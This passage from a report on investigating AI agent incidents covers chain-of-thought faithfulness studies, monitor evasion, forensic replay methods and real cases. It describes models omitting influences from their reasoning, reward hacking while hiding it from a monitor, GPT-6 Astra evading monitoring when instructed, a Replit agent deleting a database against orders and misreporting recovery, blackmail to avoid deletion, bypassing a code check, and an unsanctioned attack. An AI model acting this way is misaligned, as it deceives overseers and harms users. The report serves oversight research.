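2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that an expert prefers B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace mentions the hint.

The switch is good evidence that the hint influenced the answer, so a trace that doesn't mention it has left out a cause.

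Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, established the method with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the answer options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models chose (A) more often on new questions and justified it with plausible arguments that didn't mention the pattern. The biasing cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks.

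Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, repeated the test on models trained to reason at length. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended it to 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* includes a smaller comparison of two models. All three studies count only answers that the hint changed:

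| Study | Model | Traces that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Yanda Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Yanda Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of 12 | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of 12 | 89.9% |
| *Faithfulness as Information Flow* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 54.3% |
| *Faithfulness as Information Flow* | Qwen3-8B | 89.4% |

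Scores vary so widely between models that one model's score is a poor guide to another's. Young found that a model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did. Scores also depend on the method used to classify traces. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Mehta (2026) reports a lower figure in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, which tested 11 models in December 2025. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Among models with several hundred trials, the rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly. There is much less to disclose when the hint didn't influence the model, so this figure doesn't belong in the table.

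The hint test can catch an omission, but it can't show that a trace is complete, because it covers only the influence the researcher planted. Models may also mention some influences more often than others. Young recounts a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern holds more widely, reviewers should worry most about influences that looked like ordinary help at the time, as the note in archive_old did.

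### Cutting or changing the trace

Another test keeps the question the same and changes the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) took traces that Claude models had written and cut them short, inserted mistakes, reworded them or replaced them with filler. They then had the model answer from the altered text. If the answer stays the same when most of the reasoning is gone, the model didn't need that reasoning. The answers depended on the traces much more in some tasks than in others.

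*Faithfulness as Information Flow* explains why a trace can pass one test and fail the other. Completeness is the condition given earlier, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0: once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing. Faithful reasoning also needs two other properties:

- **Sufficiency:** the trace contains enough to predict the answer. Formally, H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer A that remains once the chain of thought C is known, is low.
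- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

Planting a hint exposes traces that leave out something that influenced the action, and editing exposes traces that the action didn't depend on. In the backup case, the agent might have kept the folder if its trace had not included the sentence "The note settles it". Even then, the trace would be incomplete if the agent accepted the note so easily only because it was short of disk space and never wrote that down.

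A finer version of the editing test measures single steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes stopping a model after each step of a maths problem, letting it finish 50 times from there, and counting how often it reaches its original answer. A step's importance is the difference it makes to that share:

importance of a step = share after the step − share before the step

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences suggesting it might have made an error. One made no difference, while the other led it to a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised the share from about 52% to 94%, an importance of 0.42. Models that judged importance by reading the text did better than a simple baseline but well below the best result possible with the data. An investigator who tries to identify the decisive sentence by reading a trace could easily pick the wrong one.

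This measure can give a low score to a sentence that influenced the action if the model would have written it in most reruns anyway. For example, if the maintenance agent wrote "the folder is obsolete" in nearly every rerun, the share would be nearly the same before and after that sentence. Its measured importance would then be close to zero, even if the deletion depended on it every time.

### Finding out when the model settled on its answer

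A model can also reach its answer early and carry on writing as if the question were open. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine open-weight models on seven sets of reasoning problems:

1. They split each trace into steps.
2. At each step, they read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and estimated the probability it gave to the correct answer.
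3. They counted the model as committed once that probability passed 30%.
4. They checked whether the written trace had reached the answer by then.

The estimate comes from a technique called the logit lens. A model processes text in a series of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into a word. The logit lens applies that conversion to an earlier layer, which shows what word the model would produce if it stopped there.

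The internal estimate matched the text on 61.9% of steps on average, with individual results ranging from 4.4% to 91.6%. In 58.0% of the mismatches that Li and colleagues classified, the estimate had already stopped changing while the model kept writing what looked like deliberation. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged, which means much of that text did not help the model reach the correct answer.

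This needn't be deceptive, since a model may be checking an answer it already has, but it changes how a reviewer should read a stated doubt. The maintenance agent decided on the folder at step 7 and noticed the overnight changes at step 8. If it had already settled on deletion by then, the doubt may never have had a real chance of stopping it, although the log makes it look as if the agent weighed the evidence before deciding.

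### From test questions to agents

Like the models in the hint tests, an agent can leave out something that changed its output and still write a convincing account. But the hint results don't measure how often agent logs give the true reason. A hint test changes one sentence and keeps everything else the same, while an agent's input contains its task, its earlier steps and many tool results, any of which might influence the next action. Exam questions also have a right answer that the model may partly know before it starts, whereas an agent often chooses between several acceptable actions.

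*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that an agent can store unfaithful reasoning in its memory and carry it into later steps. A stated reason that had no influence on the agent's original action could then cause a later one.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested agents directly in *Computation, Not Memory*, using a task quite close to the backup case. A simulated file system contains three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent has to archive every unlocked log file and never touch a locked one. From time to time, a background job switches the lock on a random file and announces which file, but not whether it is now locked, so the agent has to work that out from the history.

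When Qwen3-8B acted without written reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete files targeted locked ones, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% when it wrote out its reasoning. On saved prompts, replacing the reasoning with a row of dots of the same length didn't produce the benefit, so the content of the reasoning mattered.

Mouseli and Moayedi then swapped the reasoning. They made two copies of a history that differed only in whether one file was locked, let the model reason about each, and pasted the reasoning from one copy into the other. These are the results for Qwen3-8B over 114 pairs:

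| Actual state of the file | Reasoning the model received | Times it moved the file |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | Its own, for the locked file | 0 |
| Locked | Written for the unlocked file | 43 |
| Unlocked | Its own, for the unlocked file | 45 |

Changing the real history while holding the reasoning fixed altered the decision in at most two pairs. This indicates that the written reasoning caused the action in this task, so the trace would have given an investigator good evidence of why the agent moved a file.

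The result is limited because both models were small and came from one developer. Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly in this test, but swapping its reasoning changed little when the lock had switched since the start of the run. The experiment established that the agents followed their reasoning, but not whether the reasoning included everything that shaped it.

When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the sentences stating whether the file was locked, the decision changed in just one pair. The models seemed to follow the plan that the trace arrived at, even after the facts behind it had changed. An investigator who finds a false sentence in a trace has therefore not necessarily found the cause of the action.

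An agent can also write down a risk and go ahead anyway. *Mind the GAP* (2026) proposes a signal that flags runs in which the trace explicitly mentions a risk and the agent still makes a forbidden tool call. If the maintenance agent's trace had included "This could be a live backup", that would prove that the thought came up, but not that it affected the agent's decision.

### When the task is too hard to do silently

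A serious objection to these findings is that many of the tests use questions a model can answer without writing anything, so any reasoning it does write can easily have no effect on the answer. If a task is too hard to do without written steps, those steps have to appear in the trace.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why a language model must write out some of its working when a problem needs more dependent steps than fit into one pass. The model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many such steps it can carry out in that pass. Once it writes an intermediate result, it can read that result and continue from there. The paper cites an idealised analysis in which a transformer (the standard design for language models) that can write t tokens can carry out any computation of t steps.

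Experiments partly support this. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that responses to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer. Responses to easier problems contained such a step less often. OpenAI asked its models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to solve a difficult maths problem secretly while working on a programming task. The maths problems needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that neither model could solve them without a monitor noticing.

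Li and colleagues found that their internal estimate and the written text tended to agree less in the settings where written reasoning improved accuracy most. This counts against the argument but doesn't refute it, since a model might depend on only the first half of its trace. Even when the trace as a whole was necessary, a reader can't assume that every line was.

The argument also helps least with a common kind of incident, in which the bad decision is an easy one. Planning an intrusion over hundreds of steps is hard enough that an agent would probably have to write much of the plan down. But a model could decide to delete a large folder with a note calling it obsolete in a single pass, then produce reasons that had no effect on the decision. Hard tasks can also contain easy bad decisions, so the difficulty of the whole task is a poor guide to how much one tool call depended on the trace.

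### The decline OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) says that GPT-6 Astra's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol". Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can tell what the model is doing. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which calls the decrease "substantial".

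OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. Astra sometimes avoided detection when instructed to, and in one test it wrote much less reasoning after being told only that a monitor would read it. OpenAI says most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it has seen no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

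The UK AI Security Institute's results, which OpenAI published in the system card, bear more directly on the argument from difficulty. The institute gave models competition maths problems to solve without written reasoning and estimated the difficulty at which each model succeeds half the time, expressed as a length of time. This was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. If that carries over to other work, models can now do many tasks without the written reasoning they used to need. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

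It also found that Astra reasons in a compressed style with more unclear phrases, although people can generally follow it. On long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing. The institute didn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent, so these results don't establish that its agent logs are useless. Findings about an older model's traces may not apply to Astra.

Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, a design in which a model runs text through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token. Several outside safety experts told Fortune they worried that other companies might take the design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they said it didn't necessarily make Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an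 industry standard.

### How training can make a trace less honest

OpenAI's worry that a model might learn to hide its thoughts follows from how developers train reasoning models. The developer scores many attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring output more likely. If the score includes a penalty whenever the trace mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Cheating without mentioning it earns a higher total score if cheating also improves the task score.

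In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating on the tests. A second model read its reasoning and penalised any sign that it meant to cheat. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning trace.

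A milder version of the problem can arise even when nobody scores the trace. Yanda Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hints, but in most settings mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* studies a similar failure with faulty code. The model gets a reward if its repair passes a set of visible tests, and an honest trace earns nothing extra, so the model can write a table of the expected outputs while its trace describes a genuine search for the bug.

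The same paper offers a partial remedy. Its training method blocks or weakens the learning signal that runs directly from the prompt to the answer, so the model has to rely more on its written reasoning. After this training, the model's shortcuts were visible in the traces more often. The experiments used small open-weight models with up to 12 billion parameters, and it isn't clear whether the method works as well on the largest models.

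Grading the summary creates the same pressure indirectly, because the summary depends on the trace, and rewarding clean summaries rewards traces that produce them. If the developer also trains the summariser, the summariser itself can learn to leave out embarrassing material. In both cases the record looks better, but an investigator learns less from it.

Operators can make this mistake without training a model. A company might revise its agent's instructions until the logged reasons no longer look alarming, or choose between two agents by how sensible their summaries sound. Both practices select for summaries that read well. It is safer to judge an agent by its actions and keep the reasoning records for review. If a summary reveals a problem, the operator should change the permissions or the task rather than the wording of the reasons.

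### Asking the agent afterwards

Developers choose whether an agent still has its earlier reasoning when someone asks it to explain an action. Mouseli and Moayedi note that the standard chat formats for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 remove earlier reasoning from the model's input before each new turn. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model that keeps all of its earlier reasoning from turn to turn.

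Having the old trace helps, but the model still writes a new answer, which the question can shape. After each trial, Mehta asked the models whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them. In 99.4% of the ordinary trials, they said they had noticed hints. Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. A simpler explanation is that the original question was still in the conversation, so a model asked about hints could reread it and find one.

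Mehta also found that when models were told to look for hints and report them, they reported hints in every trial that contained one, but also in 68.2% of trials that contained none. Similarly, someone who asks an agent "Why did you ignore the warning?" may get an account of ignoring a warning even if there wasn't one.

The best-known example involves Replit, whose coding agent builds software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an application. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. In exchanges Lemkin posted online, the agent said it had run the command without permission because it "panicked" when database queries came back empty. It also said that a rollback, which restores an earlier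 version, couldn't recover the data.

The agent was right about the deletion and the order to change nothing, and Lemkin could confirm both without it. But it was wrong that a rollback would fail. Lemkin tried one and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

No public evidence confirmed the agent's claim that it panicked. Empty results may well have prompted the command, and a log could show whether the agent received them just before running it. But a person might say "panicked" after such a mistake, and a model trained on human writing could produce the word without having any internal state resembling panic. The agent was also wrong about a fact regarding its own system that people could check, so its claim of panic, which nobody can check, deserves no extra trust.

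Such explanations are still worth collecting as leads. If an agent mentions empty query results, the investigator knows where in the log to look. Investigators should ask neutral questions, such as "What happened between 02:00 and 02:20?", and should record the exact wording of each question and what was in the model's input when it answered.

### What measurements inside the model can add

A model can easily write reasoning that didn't cause its action, so some researchers look for evidence in its activations, the numbers it computes internally. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from the activations, such as whether a file is locked. A probe doesn't depend on the written reasoning, so it can reveal information that the trace leaves out.

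It is much harder to show that the model used that information. In the file-system experiment, Mouseli and Moayedi examined 112 cases in which Qwen3-8B, acting without reasoning, tried to move or delete a locked log file. In 106 of them, the history included a statement that the file was locked, and its status had not changed since. When asked directly about such files, the model answered almost perfectly, so the information was available even though the agent broke the rule. Similarly, a probe that detected "this folder is a backup" in the maintenance agent would not show whether the agent used that information.

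Probes also fail in the cases that matter most, when the last stated value is out of date. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes for Qwen3-8B scored between 0.83 and 0.97 when the last stated lock value was still current, but between 0.47 and 0.69 after the lock had switched. Overall, they did hardly better than a simple classifier that used only the words in the prompt.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. Mouseli and Moayedi took activations from a run in which a file was locked, copied them into a run in which it was unlocked, and measured how far the output shifted. The model's answer to a question about the lock depended mostly on the words of the question, while its action depended more on the earlier history. An agent's answer about what it believed can therefore depend on different information than the action it is meant to explain.

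All of these methods need access to the model's internals. An operator with an open-weight model can rerun the agent and take the measurements, but only the provider can do this for a rented model. The investigator also has to know what to look for. Li and colleagues tracked the correct answer to each question, but a decision about a folder has no predefined correct answer. For the deleted backup, the nearest equivalent would be the probability of the delete command after each sentence of the trace, which could show whether the agent had settled on the command before it opened the note.

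## How investigators reconstruct why an action was taken

A summary may misstate the trace, and the trace may misstate the cause, so neither can settle why an agent acted. Investigators have to combine them with records of what the agent read and did, and then test the explanation they arrive at. A sensible order of work is:

1. Secure the records and the exact model version.
2. Build a timeline from sources the agent could not alter.
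3. Find the step at which the agent made the decision.
4. Read the summary as a hypothesis.
5. Check it against the trace and the agent's inputs.
6. Test rival explanations.
7. State a conclusion and how confident you are in each part of it.

The order matters because evidence disappears quickly, and because people who start with the agent's own account tend to look for whatever fits it.

### Securing the records

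The company that lost its backup should stop the agent, suspend the automatic deletion of logs, and copy everything to a machine the agent can't reach. The copy should include the task, standing instructions, tool definitions and settings in force that night, as well as the encrypted reasoning blocks, even though the company can't read them. Ezell and colleagues ask for the exact version of the model and of the software around it, since rerunning a later version would test a different agent. They also recommend keeping details of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it.

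The provider holds other records and may not keep them for long. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. An operator should therefore ask the provider in writing, on the first day, to preserve its records of the run. The operator should also ask how long the model version will remain available.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics" (finding out why a model took a harmful action), lists the full message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum needed for a rerun. Even these may not be enough if the agent used live outside services, though a language model might be able to simulate their replies. The maintenance agent's run is easier to recreate. The backup is gone, but dummy files with the same names, sizes and dates would look the same to an agent that only lists them.

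### Building the timeline

A log on the maintenance agent's own disk is weak evidence, since the agent could have changed it. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Nothing suggests that the maintenance agent did this, but an investigator can't rule it out by reading the agent's own log. Records on other machines give a firmer timeline:

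| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May, 22:00 | The backup job writes to archive_old | The job's log, on the database server |
| 12 May, 02:11 | The agent opens the note (step 7) | The agent's log and the provider's record of the request |
| 12 May, 02:14 | The delete command runs (step 9) | The agent's log and the operating system's record, stored elsewhere |
| 12 May, 22:00 | The backup job fails because the folder is missing | The job's log |

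The investigator already knows what changed the files overnight but has not yet read any of the agent's reasons. If the operating system had recorded the loss at 02:12, the investigator would need to find out whether the two clocks were out of sync or another program had deleted the folder first.

### Finding the step where the agent decided

The action that does the damage often comes later than the decision behind it. Researchers who study failed runs look for the decisive error step, which *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines as the earliest critical error that caused the failure:

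t_err = min { t : action t is incorrect and contributed to the failure }

The deletion came at step 9, but the decisive error could be at step 7, where the agent accepted the note, or at step 8, where it dismissed the changed files. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls labels for such steps costly and often ambiguous, because choosing the step can take considerable expertise.

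The definition also assumes that somebody knows the run failed. The maintenance agent freed the required space, so an automatic check of the task would have recorded a success. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently and show the consequences many steps later, unlike an ordinary program, which stops with an error at the point of failure.

Current models are not reliable at finding the step from a transcript. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested them on Who&When, a collection of failed runs in which each transcript has a labelled mistake. These are the shares in which commercial models named exactly the right step:

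| Model | Short transcripts (9 steps on average) | Long transcripts (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |

Random guessing would find the step in very roughly 11% of the short transcripts and 3% of the long ones, so the models do much better than chance. But they are wrong more often than right on the long ones, and 29 steps is short for a working agent. The percentages imply test sets of 63 short and 28 long transcripts, so the gap between 25% and 39% is only four transcripts, too few to rank the models. When several agents work together, the models are better at naming the agent responsible than at finding the step. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long transcripts.

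Zheng and colleagues also used labelled failures to train probes on the activations of seven small open-weight models. The probes found the step containing the error in 37% to 48% of the short transcripts, whereas the best prompting method for each model found it in 11% to 24%. The models' activations therefore contain more information about the error than their answers do. An operator could use such probes only with an open-weight model and labelled failures to train them on.

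Other methods break the search into smaller questions. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes AgentRx, which has a model write rules that a correct run should satisfy, checks every step against them, and gives the results to a second model to judge. In the backup case, a rule such as "confirm that another copy exists before deleting a folder" would flag step 9. *FALAT* (2026) and *DeFA* (2026) trace which steps depend on which earlier ones. Starting from the deletion, this would lead back to the note at step 7 and the folder size at step 5. Both papers report higher accuracy than the methods they used for comparison. An investigator can use any of these tools to shortlist steps, but should read the transcript around each one.

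### Reading the summary as a hypothesis

The investigator opens the summary only at this point, to look for hypotheses to test. *Model Incrimination* (2026), which investigates concerning behaviour in six test environments, takes hypotheses about what drove the model from its chain of thought, then tests them by changing the environment. This works even if the reasoning is unfaithful, because a false hypothesis will fail the test.

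Readable reasoning is hard to replace at this stage. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* considers an imaginary tool that perfectly answers any yes-or-no question about a model's reasoning. An investigator would still need to know which questions to ask. Few people would think to ask whether an agent had mistaken last night's files for leftovers from an old job, but a single line of the summary suggests it.

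The summary will also steer the investigator towards causes that the agent wrote about. The framework in Ezell and colleagues' paper helps with this, because it lists causes that the agent may never have mentioned. They adapted it from methods for investigating human error in fields such as aviation, and it treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes of three types:

- **System factors** stay the same wherever someone uses the agent. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
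- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular situation: how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it received.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in how the agent handled the situation. It may fail to notice something, misunderstand it, choose badly between options, or carry out its choice incorrectly.

Cognitive errors come closest to the harm, but system and contextual factors lead to them. Ezell and colleagues don't claim that agents think as people do. They use the cognitive terms to generate hypotheses, and they match each type of cause with the records that could test it:

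| Type of cause | Records that help | Possible causes in the backup case |
|---|---|---|
| System | Standing instructions, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs | Instructions to finish without asking anyone; training that rewards completed tasks |
| Contextual | The user's prompt, retrieved text, tool versions, permissions and errors | An outdated note; a vague task; an account that could delete anything |
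| Cognitive | Reasoning traces, the agent's responses and actions | Treating the note as current; dismissing the changed files; not considering a move to another disk |

Reasoning traces, actions and log metadata such as timestamps can help with all three types. The categories sometimes overlap, and Ezell and colleagues advise choosing whichever one leads to a useful fix. The company could date its notes, restrict the agent's account and change its instructions without deciding which cause was the "real" one.

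The summary of the deletion fits a contextual cause followed by a cognitive error. It gives the note as evidence, and it shows that the agent saw a warning sign and explained it away. It gives no support to the idea that the agent missed the changed files. But several other explanations would produce the same summary:

| Explanations that the summary can't separate | Evidence that could separate them |
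|---|---|
| The note persuaded the agent, or the agent already wanted the space and used the note to justify its choice | Reruns without the note, and with a smaller space target |
| The agent never considered a backup, or the summary left this out | The full trace |
| The task's wording led the agent to assume permission, or the model would assume it under any wording | Reruns with a reworded task |
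| The agent had some evidence of an old job, or it guessed | The tool results before step 8 |

Investigators can check the summary against the trace to see whether it left anything out, and the trace against the agent's inputs to see whether the agent had the facts it needed. Suppose the file list at step 8 included `customers_2026-05-11.sql.gz`. The agent then had strong evidence of a current database backup and misread or ignored it. If the list contained only names such as `part_0031.bin`, the agent drew a conclusion from too little information. The reasoning could be word for word the same in both cases. Engineers might hope a better model would avoid the first mistake, but the second calls for a rule that makes the agent check.

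### Testing the note by replay

A replay test runs the agent again from a saved state with one thing changed. In the backup case, the investigator restores the state just after the agent asked, at step 7, to open the note. The tool returns the real note in half the runs and a neutral text of similar length in the other half, so that only the content differs. The agent then reasons afresh and continues on an isolated copy of the disk with dummy files. The investigator decides the number of runs and what counts as a deletion before starting.

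One run in each condition would prove very little, because the model's output varies from run to run. Here are invented results for 40 runs in each:

| What the agent read | Deleted the folder | Kept it | Share that deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The misleading note | 31 | 9 | 77.5% |
| Neutral text | 4 | 36 | 10.0% |

The difference is 67.5 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval follows from the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance:

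standard error = √(0.775 × 0.225 / 40 + 0.100 × 0.900 / 40) ≈ 0.081

interval = 0.675 ± 1.96 × 0.081 ≈ 0.52 to 0.83

So the note raised the deletion rate by between 52 and 83 percentage points. Newcombe's formula, which is better suited to small samples, gives 48 to 79 and leads to the same conclusion. If the note made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance less than once in a million tests.

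This shows that the note makes the agent much more likely to delete the folder in this situation. It doesn't prove that the note caused the original deletion, since the agent also deleted the folder in 10% of runs without it. But in 1,000 such runs, about 775 would end in deletion with the note and about 100 without it, so at most 100 of the 775 deletions would have happened anyway. The note would therefore make the difference in at least 675 of them, or 87%. If the original run was typical of runs with the note, there is at least a roughly 87% chance that the note caused the deletion. Sampling error makes this figure less precise than it looks, and the original run may not have been typical if the model version or anything the agent saw was different.

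The result also doesn't show how the note worked. The agent might have found it convincing, or it might have been short of space and used the note as an excuse. Either would raise the deletion rate. In a second test, investigators could lower the target from 200 GB to 10 GB, which the agent could reach by compressing old logs. If it still deleted the folder about as often, the need for space would be a poor explanation for why it accepted the note. The nine runs in which the agent read the note and kept the folder are also worth reading, because they may contain the check that the original run lacked.

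Researchers have used the same approach on real models. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a study by Hopman and colleagues of models that blackmail people who threaten to delete them, which looks like self-preservation. When they removed one instruction telling the model to consider what its situation meant for its goals, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. Macar and colleagues found that the sentences about self-preservation in the reasoning had a negligible effect on the rate. An investigator who took those sentences as the reason for the blackmail would have been wrong.

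The essay also describes a case involving Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. The model had to add an automatic check to some code and save the change, but the check blocked the save because the code already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, the model got around the check, against its instructions. Its reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", which suggested what the essay calls laziness. If that was right, the model should have cheated less when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. Another possible explanation was that the model misunderstood its instructions and thought it should leave the errors alone. But when the investigators asked it about the situation in the third person, it never gave that explanation.

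### Stating the conclusion

The Kimi investigators also asked whether the model knew that its developers would disapprove. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if it didn't realise it was causing harm. The distinction affects the remedy, because a filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should stop a mistaken agent, but a misaligned one would look for a way around it. The investigators let Kimi choose a narrow review that could hide its work, and it didn't do so more often after cheating. They found no substantial evidence of misalignment, but acknowledge that they could be wrong because the model might have recognised the test.

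Nobody has direct access to the true reason for comparison. *Model Incrimination* therefore relies on independent experiments that lead to the same finding. An investigator should do likewise and give each finding its own level of confidence, because some parts of an explanation will have much better support than others. For the deleted backup, the report might read:

| Finding | Confidence | Basis |
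|---|---|---|
| The agent's command deleted the only backup | Very high | Agent's log, operating system's record, failed backup job |
| The note makes this agent much more likely to delete the folder | High | Replay test |
| The note made the difference in the original run | Fairly high | Replay test, summary and trace |
| The agent noticed the changed files | High | Tool result and trace at step 8 |
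| The doubt about those files had a real chance of stopping the agent | Unknown | Needs a replay from step 8 |
| The agent knew it was destroying a backup | No evidence for it | Trace and tool results |
| Training made the model too ready to trust notes | Unknown | Needs the provider's help |

The company can act before it resolves the unknowns, because having the agent move folders to another disk instead of deleting them would have saved the backup under every explanation in the table.

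### When the reasoning is missing or the records conflict

If the log has no reasoning summary or trace, the investigator should first find out why, since the provider may still have the reasoning or be able to decrypt an encrypted copy in the log. Even without the reasoning, the transcript shows what the agent read before it acted, what it could have read but didn't, and how its behaviour changed after each tool result. If the agent had listed several folders but looked for files to delete only in the one containing the note, that would suggest the note influenced its choice.

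The replay test also works without the original reasoning, because it compares the agent's actions. An investigator can request summaries during the reruns. These show how the model tends to reason in that situation and can suggest hypotheses, but the report must not present them as the reasons for the original action. A partly uncertain conclusion is acceptable, such as "the note probably prompted the deletion, and how the agent interpreted the changed files is unknown."

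When records conflict, it helps to separate what happened from why. To establish what happened, investigators should give more weight to records the agent could not change than to the agent's own. To establish what the agent was considering, they should give more weight to text from the time of the action than to anything the agent said later, and more to the reasoning trace than to its summary. If the reasoning conflicts with the action, for example if the agent wrote that it would move a folder and then deleted it, they should suspect a faulty command or a trace that does not reflect the agent's actual reasoning, and test for both.

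SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real organisation's machine during a security exercise. Only 1% of the model's reasoning blocks raised the possibility that the machine belonged to an outsider, and those blocks came close together. When Anthropic later questioned the model, 79% of its answers described the target as built for the exercise, and the other 21% described it as a real machine that was still part of the exercise. None treated an uninvolved organisation as the likely owner, so an investigator with only those answers would have had no sign that the model had raised that possibility during the attack.

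### When there are too many transcripts to read

After one bad deletion, an operator will want to know whether its agents have made the same mistake before. The search may involve far more transcripts than anyone can read, and it has to begin with a complete list of runs because reviewers can't find an incident in a run that isn't listed. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions for incidents and reported three. It later found that it had missed a set of sessions that contained the Opus 4.6 attack, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

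Automated searches can then narrow the field, but people need to check the runs that a search rejects as well as the ones it finds. Suppose the operator in the earlier cost example, with 2,000 runs a day, searches ten days of logs for deletions that relied on an outdated note. The search flags 300 of the 20,000 runs. Reviewers read random samples from both groups:

| Group | Runs | Read by hand | Real cases in the sample | Estimated real cases |
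|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 60 | 45 | 225 |
| Not flagged | 19,700 | 400 | 2 | About 100 |

If the reviewers had read only flagged runs, they would have reported about 225 cases and missed roughly 100 more. The estimate of missed cases is very uncertain because it is based on two cases in a sample of 400 unflagged runs. The true number could be anywhere from about a dozen to about 350, so the operator may need to read more unflagged runs or improve the search.

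A random sample can help estimate how common something is, but it can easily miss a single decisive passage. If 1% of the reasoning blocks in a run contain the crucial doubt, a random sample of 50 blocks will miss it about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). For a serious incident, a person should read the steps before and after the decision in full. A model can read the rest, but METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, described the AI analysis in the Hugging Face investigation as "very credulous" (The Indian Express, *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). One precaution, apparently untested, is to have the model describe the agent's actions from the tool calls alone before showing it the agent's reasons.

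### METR's proposal for independent investigations

An operator can trace a deletion to an outdated note, but only the company that trained the model can find out why the model relies on such notes. On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for investigating such questions after serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and made-up results.

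The proposed questions begin with the misbehaviour itself:

- Which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active?
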